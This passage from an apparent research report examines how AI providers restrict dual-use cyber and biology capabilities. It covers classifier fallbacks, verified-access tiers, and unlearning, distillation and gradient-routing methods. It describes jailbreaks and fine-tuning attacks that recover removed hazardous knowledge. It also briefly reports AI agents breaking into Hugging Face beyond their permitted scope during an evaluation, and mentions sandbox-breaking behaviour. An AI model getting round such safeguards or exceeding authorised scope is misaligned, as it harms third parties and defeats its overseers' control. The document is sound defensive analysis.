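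paddo concludes that the safeguard hands the riskiest-looking requests to the model that is least able to resist manipulation. This seems right as a description of the product, but the figures don't compare the two models fairly. The classifiers decide which model gets which request, so Fable 5.1 may have kept the easier ones. Even zero successes in 369 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 0.8%, if the attempts were independent. A fair comparison would send the same attacks to both models with the classifiers off.

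The fallbacks have a similar effect on ordinary misuse. In a passage that paddo quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks did slightly worse in alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models sometimes helped with requests the stronger model would have refused. Replacing Opus 4.8 with a more robust fallback would reduce both problems. But the fallback also determines what the public can do, and a newer model such as Opus 5 is far better at writing exploits, so Anthropic would have to rely more on that model's own safeguards.

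### The price on permitted work

Since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, any difference between their scores on harmless tasks, apart from chance, is the price of the safeguards. Anthropic's launch page for 5.1 made the comparison possible by listing both. paddo reports the results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proof:

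| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |

None of these fields is cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributes the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to tasks where its cyber safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 scored about 8% lower than the unrestricted model on work that the classifiers were not meant to block.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points. If the errors are independent, the 5.1-point difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the difference is less than twice its standard error. Anthropic also describes these safeguards as "earlier, less precise" ones, so customers may have lost less. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened, which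 can overstate the loss for users whose fallback model finishes the task.

Fable 5 did much worse than its successor, but the underlying model also improved, so that comparison doesn't show how much better classifiers helped. Anthropic's count of false positives reflects the classifiers more directly, and in cybersecurity it was about 60% lower for version 5.1 than for Fable 5. Version 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

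*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) again describes one underlying model with stronger safeguards on the public product. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. These can both be true if the classifiers have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But raising the threshold for blocking would also reduce the number of blocks, and it would weaken the safeguards. To tell which happened, testers would have to run the same attacks against both versions and check whether more of them succeed against the newer one.

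## Verified users and permissive variants at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. Even a very accurate classifier can't tell which, so OpenAI and Anthropic check who the user is and relax some safeguards for those who pass.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

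At first, Anthropic itself chose the members of its upper tier, through an access scheme called Project Glasswing. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying before Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments in June.

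For other security professionals, Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models at a single level. On 6 October 2026, it expanded the programme to three levels and added Mythos 5.1. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the levels as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
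|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only, reviewed together with the US government |
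| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Access has changed most at the lowest level. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now use Mythos after showing a passport or similar document, possibly taking a live selfie, and describing their security work. Six months earlier, a large company might have lobbied for access to the same model and not received it.

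Red Team Access requires evidence of a track record. An established testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a recent report or client reference. The novice Clymer and colleagues describe, who has less than $30,000, would struggle to produce all of this. The same novice might well get Defense Access under their own name. A passport is little evidence of what its holder intends, so the identity check at that level works mainly as a deterrent.

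Approval changes the classifiers but not the model's weights. Defense Access lifts many of the blocks on lower-risk dual-use work, and Red Team Access lifts blocks on exploit development, which Fable 5 refuses to help the public with. Some requests stay forbidden at every level, including help with extortion, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may still have legitimate requests blocked. The programme does not change safeguards in other fields, so it does not help the virologist at the vaccine laboratory.

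### OpenAI's settings and separate models

OpenAI opened its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, and individuals could apply for a model of this class much earlier than at Anthropic. They proved their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processed. In April, OpenAI added a model for the highest tier, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it described as a variant of GPT-5.4 "trained to be cyber-permissive" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*).

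Since then, OpenAI has used two methods side by side. It relaxes the safeguards around a general model, and it trains a separate model for security work. In August, it named the corresponding access tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, although Red now includes both methods.

| Product | What OpenAI changed | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Classifiers refuse less | Those of the general model |
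| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | External safeguards removed | Those of the general model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Those of the general model |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fine-tuning to make it more permissive | A variant of GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Training mainly to make it more permissive | A separate variant |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training for permissiveness and for skill | A variant built on GPT-5.6 Sol |
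| GPT-6 Cyber | Training to find and confirm flaws while staying within an agreed scope | A separate model |

The evidence for the first three rows is that OpenAI describes only a change in safeguards. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* lists the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol as the model behind that name, while OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI says selecting the Red setting for a request to another model doesn't switch the user to a cyber model.

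OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels differ. A user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw. The default GPT-5.5 declines, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the code. When the user then asks the model to try the code on a live server, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for attacking live servers and confirms that it works on a local test service.

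For the next generation, OpenAI measured how often each product responds to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the results:

| Product | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
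| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the external safeguards closed only 0.5 points of the 93.5-point gap between the public product and GPT-5.6-Cyber. For these requests, almost all of the restriction comes from refusals trained into the model's weights. The test provides little evidence about everyday defensive work such as analysing malware, which is the intended use of Daybreak Blue.

It also measures willingness more than skill. In ExploitBench, the Chrome test that Anthropic also used, GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The general model evidently has much of the skill it refuses to use in the other test. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits in an easier setting, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that included report writing, and OpenAI attributes this to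 the model's shorter reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on every task, but OpenAI's results contradict this.

The cyber models have since diverged further in skill from the general ones. OpenAI originally expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to be little more skilled than GPT-5.5. After an update in June, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November) introduces the latest of these models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

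### Permission in a setting or in the weights

OpenAI can apply a setting to a new general model without first training a variant, and can withdraw it without changing the weights. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the relaxed safeguards are off until an approved user switches them on, so approved users don't have to work with relaxed safeguards all the time. The setting also leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI can raise the entry requirement as models improve. Users with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol, but they need Daybreak Red to get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra.

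Whether a second set of weights protects anything depends on what the variant's extra training changed. If it only removed refusals, the public model already has the skill, and members of the public need only a jailbreak that works on that model. If it added skill, the public model lacks the added part, so no prompt can elicit it. GPT-5.5-Cyber was originally close to the first case, while GPT-6 Cyber is closer to the second. For GPT-6 Cyber's additional skill, OpenAI has something like the two separately trained models that Roland and colleagues call the gold standard.

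The variant has its own drawbacks. OpenAI trained it to refuse less, so refusals offer less protection if someone gets past the access controls. Extra training can have side effects, such as the shorter reports. Variants also become outdated, and OpenAI will remove the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. Someone who stole the variant's weights would get a model without most of its refusals, though fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a stolen general model quite cheaply. People who have only an account can't do this with either Daybreak product, because OpenAI doesn't offer customers fine-tuning on them.

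### Matching credentials to answers

Both programmes grant access to a kind of work. Wybitul proposes a finer control that matches a user's verified credentials to the category of each answer. Experts in a field would sort its knowledge by risk. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for editing genes with CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies the answer's category and the system looks up the user's credentials. The system then releases the answer or tells the user which credential is missing. In doubtful cases, it could record the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

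The virologist, who has the certificate, gets a full answer to the question about antibodies and viral surface proteins. The anonymous stranger who asks the same question is told that a certificate is necessary. Splitting the question into innocent-looking pieces would help the stranger less than it does now, because the pieces could be restricted too.

Other people are harder to classify. A doctoral student who models proteins on a computer may never handle a live virus and so have no reason to get a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse the student an answer that is partly in immunology textbooks. A certified virologist with bad intentions would get full access, because the certificate covers the ability to handle pathogens safely but not the holder's plans. A third researcher may live in a country that issues no such certificate. Wybitul suggests manual approval for cases like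 this, which brings back individual judgement.

The classifier also needs a boundary for the restricted category. An explanation of why flu vaccines need regular updates will mention surface proteins, and with enough detail, it becomes the answer that is withheld from unverified users.

Wybitul points out that a provider could ask for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, so legitimate users could only gain access. But this version would not restrict anything that models answer today. Protecting against attackers who split up their questions requires restricting some of those answers, which users without a certificate would then lose. Proof of identity costs under $2 per person, but the provider would hold records linking people's names to sensitive questions. Wybitul proposes the scheme without testing it, so its error rates are unknown.

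### Getting in through an account

An outsider who logs in as an approved user needs no jailbreak or elicitation. The model responds as it would to the account's owner, so the share of the gap recovered is close to 1 until someone closes the account.

Stolen logins are the easiest form of this to prevent. Since September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. These devices resist phishing because they respond only to the genuine website. Anthropic already requires a phishing-resistant second login factor for Red Team Access. Defense Access currently requires a second factor, which will have to be phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026.

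Programs log in with API keys, strings of characters that work for anyone who copies them. Anthropic limits Defense Access keys to seven days and will ban them on the same date in December. To use GPT-6 Cyber through the API, a customer must connect from an approved internet address, so a copied key alone is not enough.

None of this stops an approved person from misusing the account or handing it to a friend. For the two higher levels, Anthropic asks for background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic mostly takes the organisation's word that these are in place, though its software enforces some rules, such as the cap on users. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the cap, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

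The cap matters because the risk grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance per year, an invented figure, of losing control of their account. If these events are independent, an organisation with 75 users has a 1 − 0.99^75 chance, or about 53%, of at least one such loss in a year. With 25 users, the chance is about 22%. This is why the most sensitive access level should have the fewest users. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to everyone, including people who do no security work.

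Both companies also have rules for members' contractors and customers. Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply in their own name. A member that does security work for clients needs separate approval. In an approved managed service, the clients receive finished reports and never prompt the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell access or build it into products, but has a separate programme for partners. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that may put the models into security products and services. OpenAI then depends on each partner to control its staff and customers.

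When prevention fails, the provider needs records to notice unusual use. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its programme, and says it deletes the data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without any retention, which leaves less to examine after a suspected theft. OpenAI doesn't grant such exemptions automatically with Daybreak, and it requires exempt users of GPT-6 Cyber to set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

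Defenders worry about data retention because their sessions may contain unpublished flaws and trade secrets. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. CyberScoop reports that users were angry that they might be training a future competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

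The companies' programme pages give no figures for stolen or shared accounts, so they can't be used to compare leakage through those accounts with leakage through jailbreaks.

An honest user on a secure account can still cause harm if the model goes beyond the systems it has permission to test, and identity checks don't address this problem. OpenAI's agents exceeded their permission in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI used a simulation of that incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to respect limits. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that customers must enforce such limits in their own networks and can't leave this to the model.

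### Who counts as a defender

Axios reported in August that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Goller said Hugging Face's staff could not use such models while responding to the July break-in. Even a two-day approval would come too late for a company that applies during an attack, so the programmes mainly help organisations that prepared in advance.

Some defenders may not get access at all. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusal, including work mainly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and a legal environment in which someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. The second reason is a sound precaution against leakage, but it could exclude a hospital's security team because of government powers the team can't control.

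The companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios argues that their choices now affect which security firms can compete, and that selective access lets them earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. OpenAI sells its own security products, so some applicants are potential rivals. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

In the companies' defence, someone has to decide who gets access, and the provider is the one that can see misuse and cut it off. Anthropic publishes its criteria, has a way for small firms to apply and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Under IAPS's strictest policy, some defenders would still have access, but someone would have to choose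 them. Involving the US government, as Anthropic does for Specialized Access, means the choice is not left entirely to a private company, but it also gives one government a say in which foreign power companies can test their systems with the best tools.

Admitting more defenders would be fairer, but each new account could be stolen or misused. Letting rejected applicants appeal to an independent body would add less of this risk, because it would admit only those the provider had wrongly turned away.

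## Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

OpenAI makes its cyber models by adding skill or permissiveness to the upper tier's copy, whereas with unlearning the provider removes a subject from the public's copy and gives approved users the original. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed this arrangement in *The WMDP Benchmark* because they expected unlearning to hurt defenders as well as attackers in fields such as hacking, where much of the knowledge is dual use. Security professionals and virologists would apply for the full model.

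A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that a model no longer contains. A classifier has to recognise every disguised question about viral surface proteins, but a model can't answer any of them if the knowledge has been fully removed. To keep offering that knowledge to some users, the provider has to host the original weights as well, and anyone who steals those gets the dangerous knowledge too.

### How RMU works

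Li and colleagues first needed a way to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. Their benchmark, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material or closely related to it. The researchers left 122 biology questions unpublished because they considered them too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public ones before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

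Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is an unlearning method that changes the output of one fairly early layer in a language model. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every word fragment, which the next layer uses. When the model reads hazardous text, training pushes the chosen layer's numbers towards large, meaningless values. When it reads harmless text, training keeps the numbers close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

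Let h(t) be the list that the chosen layer now produces at fragment t, and h₀(t) the list from the frozen copy. Let u be a random direction of length 1, which the researchers draw once and then keep fixed, and let c set how far to push. Training minimises

L = mean over hazardous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + λ · mean over harmless text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving everything else. For a model called Yi, with 34 billion weights, the researchers set c to 300. Suppose, to keep the example small, that a list has only two numbers, that the original list is (1, 2) and that u is (0.6, 0.8). On a hazardous passage, training pushes (1, 2) towards (180, 240). On a harmless passage, it penalises any move away from (1, 2).

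The later layers learned to work with numbers of ordinary size, so they can do little with the inflated ones. An earlier version of the method pushed the numbers in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding, but further tests showed that the effect came from the size of the push. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

The hazardous text consisted of the biology papers that the questions were based on and selected passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The harmless text came from Wikipedia. The researchers did not train on the questions, because they wanted to remove a whole subject using only a sample of it.

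### What the model lost

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU for Yi and for Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Yi before | Yi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP hacking | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 |
| All exam subjects (MMLU) | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
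| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

Yi's WMDP biology score above guessing fell by about 89%, while its overall score on exam subjects fell by only two points. But Yi also lost all its measurable knowledge of ordinary virology, so a nursing student would get no useful help with an introductory course. The Wikipedia text did not mark where harmless virology ends. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts in biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the harmless texts were clearly different from the dangerous ones, because similar texts could reteach the model the subject.

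The same thing happened with harmless subjects. When the researchers removed knowledge of two areas of law from Zephyr, its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, although they wanted to keep its knowledge of jurisprudence. They did not try to remove chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage.

Early tests of RMU's security were encouraging. On one biology question and one hacking question, an automated search found jailbreaks for the original Yi in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Simple probes of the unlearned version's internal activity did little better than guessing. But Li and colleagues suspected that RMU, which changes only three layers, might hide knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned 7-billion-weight model further on the hacking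 texts, its score recovered.

### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune an unlearned model to see whether the knowledge returns faster than the model could have learned it for the first time. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, then fine-tuned the resulting models on at most 128 examples for at most 16 steps (weight updates).

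Fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of the WMDP biology score for every unlearning method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples restored over 25 points. Only Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) resisted most of the fine-tuning, but it had already impaired the model's fluency.

In the test described earlier, Deeb and Roger used more training but chose the material more carefully. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts, going through them up to six times, and tested it on 157 others. The three unlearning methods they tried were RMU, training that directly makes the forbidden text less probable, and training on wrong answers. The recovery of at least 88% holds for unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they applied RMU so forcefully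 that accuracy on other material fell to the level of guessing, retraining still recovered most of the dates the model was supposed to have forgotten.

Work from 2026 has not overturned these results. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still cites Deeb and Roger's result and warns that harmless fine-tuning on another task can accidentally undo unlearning. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering with a model's weights, and *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks for comparing them.

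### Hidden knowledge or fast learning

A few dozen examples contain little information. If a model answers hundreds of difficult questions correctly after seeing them, most of the answers must have come from elsewhere, most likely the model's weights. The password-locked models recovered their capabilities in much the same way. But a test score can also rise quickly for other reasons.

The new examples might contain the answers, which is a real concern for Che and colleagues, who fine-tuned on biology papers. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using unrelated facts, and they checked this using invented birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on four fifths of them. It then scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing.

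The model might also learn tricks for multiple-choice tests. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A model could therefore rise from 26% to 46% without knowing any biology. Most of the models in Che and colleagues' study ended well above 46%, between 57% and 71%, so tricks are at most part of the explanation.

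A third possibility is that the model relearns quickly because it still knows neighbouring subjects, as a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly without ever having known it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models with 100 million weights. One had learned English and Korean, the other only English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly identical, then trained both on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other.

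A third model started from random weights and was trained to give the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had similar knowledge of English to build on, so the head start must have come from traces of Korean in the old weights. The same happened when the skills to be removed were multiplication and division. This is the clearest evidence that good behaviour after unlearning is a poor measure of what remains, though the models were tiny.

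One account of how the traces survive concerns the amount of change that unlearning makes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains that one common method leaves the weights at a sharp minimum, a point where the model gives the desired answers but where a small shift in the weights spoils the effect. Fine-tuning supplies that shift. A remedy is to train for the worst small shift δ instead of for the current weights θ alone:

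min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

Here L measures how badly the model meets the unlearning goals, and ρ limits the size of the shift. Lee and colleagues included a method of this kind in their comparison and found that it also deteriorated markedly under longer retraining.

Some knowledge seems removable. Two of Deeb and Roger's three methods kept recovery below 35% for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned only through recent fine-tuning. Facts from the original training, which are the ones that matter for virology, are harder to remove. Testing a method on newly taught, invented facts may therefore overstate how well it works.

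Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger also point out that their design doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into unrelated facts.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

The alternative is to remove the subject from the training data before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion word fragments. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as names of pathogens. The stricter version removed any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase and restored the harmless ones.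 Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about it, twice over, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million fragments. That is about 600 times as much text as Roland and colleagues used in their test. The models' scores on the dangerous questions stayed low, and their resistance was more than ten times that of the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text had no effect on them, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, the retraining method that had protected some of the password-locked models.

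O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker would be getting good training material, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce. They don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier in itself. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone who can run it can probably run it for longer.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

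This is a weakness in a model whose weights are public, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that it could be useful to a provider with two tiers. Everyone would use the same filtered model, but only trusted users' sessions, such as the virologist's, could draw on a database of restricted documents. Ordinary software could enforce the restriction, as with the salary records, because the restricted facts would be outside the weights.

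The virologist might still get worse answers than from a model trained on the subject. The test questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so answering them shows that the model can find a stated fact, but not necessarily design an experiment. The stranger could also paste in published papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the stranger could read those papers without the model, but this is less reassuring if the model can explain what the stranger can't follow.

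The approach suits facts better than skills. A model probably learns to find security flaws from much of the same material that teaches it to program, and no database could supply the skill to a model that lacked it. The experiments covered only biology and used small models that weren't trained to hold conversations. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. They found that it doesn't reliably prevent general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

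### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Filtering the training data can't help a model that has already been trained, and retraining a leading model without the forbidden documents would be enormously expensive. Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper way to get a similar result. Their third model learned Korean slowly because it had started from random weights. They therefore use an ordinary method to make a model unlearn a subject, then train a new model with random weights to imitate it, a process called distillation. The new model sees only the old one's outputs, which no longer display the forbidden skill, so it learns the other skills but little of the hidden one.

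In experiments on small language and arithmetic models, distillation made relearning much slower for all three unlearning methods tested. In some cases the distilled copy was nearly as resistant to relearning as a model trained on filtered data. But the result depends on how good the unlearned model is. On arithmetic, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another method, and the distilled copy of the RMU model was also less resistant.

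A full copy takes a lot of computing, so the researchers developed a version that damages the existing weights instead of replacing them. If θ stands for the weights after unlearning and N for random noise, the copy starts from

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

and then learns to imitate the undamaged model. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, the copy starts from random weights. Values in between keep part of the old network, which makes the imitation cheaper but leaves more of the hidden skill. The setting α had much more influence on resistance than β.

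At the strongest settings, this produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining needed. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the original training data. For the largest models, even 60% of a training run would be very expensive. But developers often distil a large model into a smaller, cheaper one anyway, and unlearning the subject first would add little to that cost. A provider could make its public product this way if it accepted that the public would get a smaller model.

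The test closest to practice gave weaker results. The researchers applied a mild version, with α = 0.25, to Gemma 2 2B, a finished model from Google, then tried seven ways of restoring its WMDP knowledge. Distillation slowed the restoration in both biology and hacking. But the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they trained the copy too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. That is plausible, but they didn't run the longer training needed to confirm it. The experiments refute the claim that unlearning can only ever hide knowledge, but they don't yet show how much training robust removal would take in a leading model, or how much general ability the model would lose.

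### Users with prompts and users with the weights

Che and colleagues attacked the same unlearned models both with prompts and by altering the models themselves, which shows how much the outsider's access matters. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology for four of their eight methods. The shares of the gap recovered are calculated from these rounded scores, with each unlearned model's own score as the intended lower tier and the original model's 70% as the upper tier.

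| Method | After unlearning | Best attack by prompt | Best attack on the model itself | Share recovered by prompt | Share recovered by altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 18% | 70% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 5% | 91% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 30% | about 100% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 2% | 19% |

Unlearning is a useful extra barrier against people who can only send prompts. Prompts recovered about 5% of the gap against circuit breaking, which may be an overestimate because the best prompt also raised the original model's score, from 70% to 75%. Some of the searches for prompts also relied on the model's internals, which a customer can't see. But each attack used only a single message, and Deeb and Roger cite attackers who got hazardous information out of an RMU model with handmade jailbreaks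 after many automated ones had failed. A provider would still need classifiers, and would have to accept that the public version knows little virology.

A customer who can fine-tune the model is in a much stronger position, since training on a few examples can restore the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues note that the provider can always apply unlearning last, just before it deploys a model. The provider would then have to repeat the unlearning on every customer's model after each round of training, and check that it hadn't damaged what the customer had paid to add.

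Once outsiders hold the weights, the provider has no such last step. Che and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge from every usable model with very little training, so ordinary unlearning offers hardly any protection here. Filtering and distillation do better because an attacker has to teach the model the subject again, which takes suitable texts and enough computing power. It is unknown how long that would hold off a determined group, since the longest of these attacks stopped after 17 hours.

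## Removable modules: storing each dual-use skill in its own part of the network

Filtering the training data gives a model one fixed set of abilities, so a provider that wants to offer a second set has to train a second model. The provider could avoid this if training stored everything about virology in a known group of weights. It could then switch that group on for the virologist at the vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues, a team mainly from AE Studio working with Anthropic, published a way to do this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

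### Choosing which weights may learn

After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction each weight should move to reduce the model's errors. Normally all the weights shift a little, so knowledge about viruses ends up spread across the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking the gradient for most weights on certain text, so that only a chosen region learns from it. The developer can delete that region after training.

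They tried this on a model with 0.7 billion weights. In each of the first eight layers, only 80 neurons could learn from 20 word fragments linked to virology, such as "virus", "antibodies" and "genome". Deleting those neurons made the model worse at handling all text, which the researchers repaired with a little training on general text. They then retrained the model on two passages of hazardous biology. Its loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next fragment, ended up 0.182 above its original value on hazardous biology and 0.032 above on general text. The difference hardly changed when they left out the 20 fragments, so the neurons had learned more of the subject than those words.

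Later work at Anthropic made the separation cleaner. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology knowledge to about 2% of the neurons in each layer, plus one of the 32 components that move information between words. They then set the weights in those parts to zero and fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text, the same amount needed by a model trained without biology and related subjects. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million.

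The Wikipedia training data contained about 137 million fragments of biology text, and relearning the subject took roughly two thirds as much. By that measure, most of the knowledge was gone. The method needed 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

### The training rule

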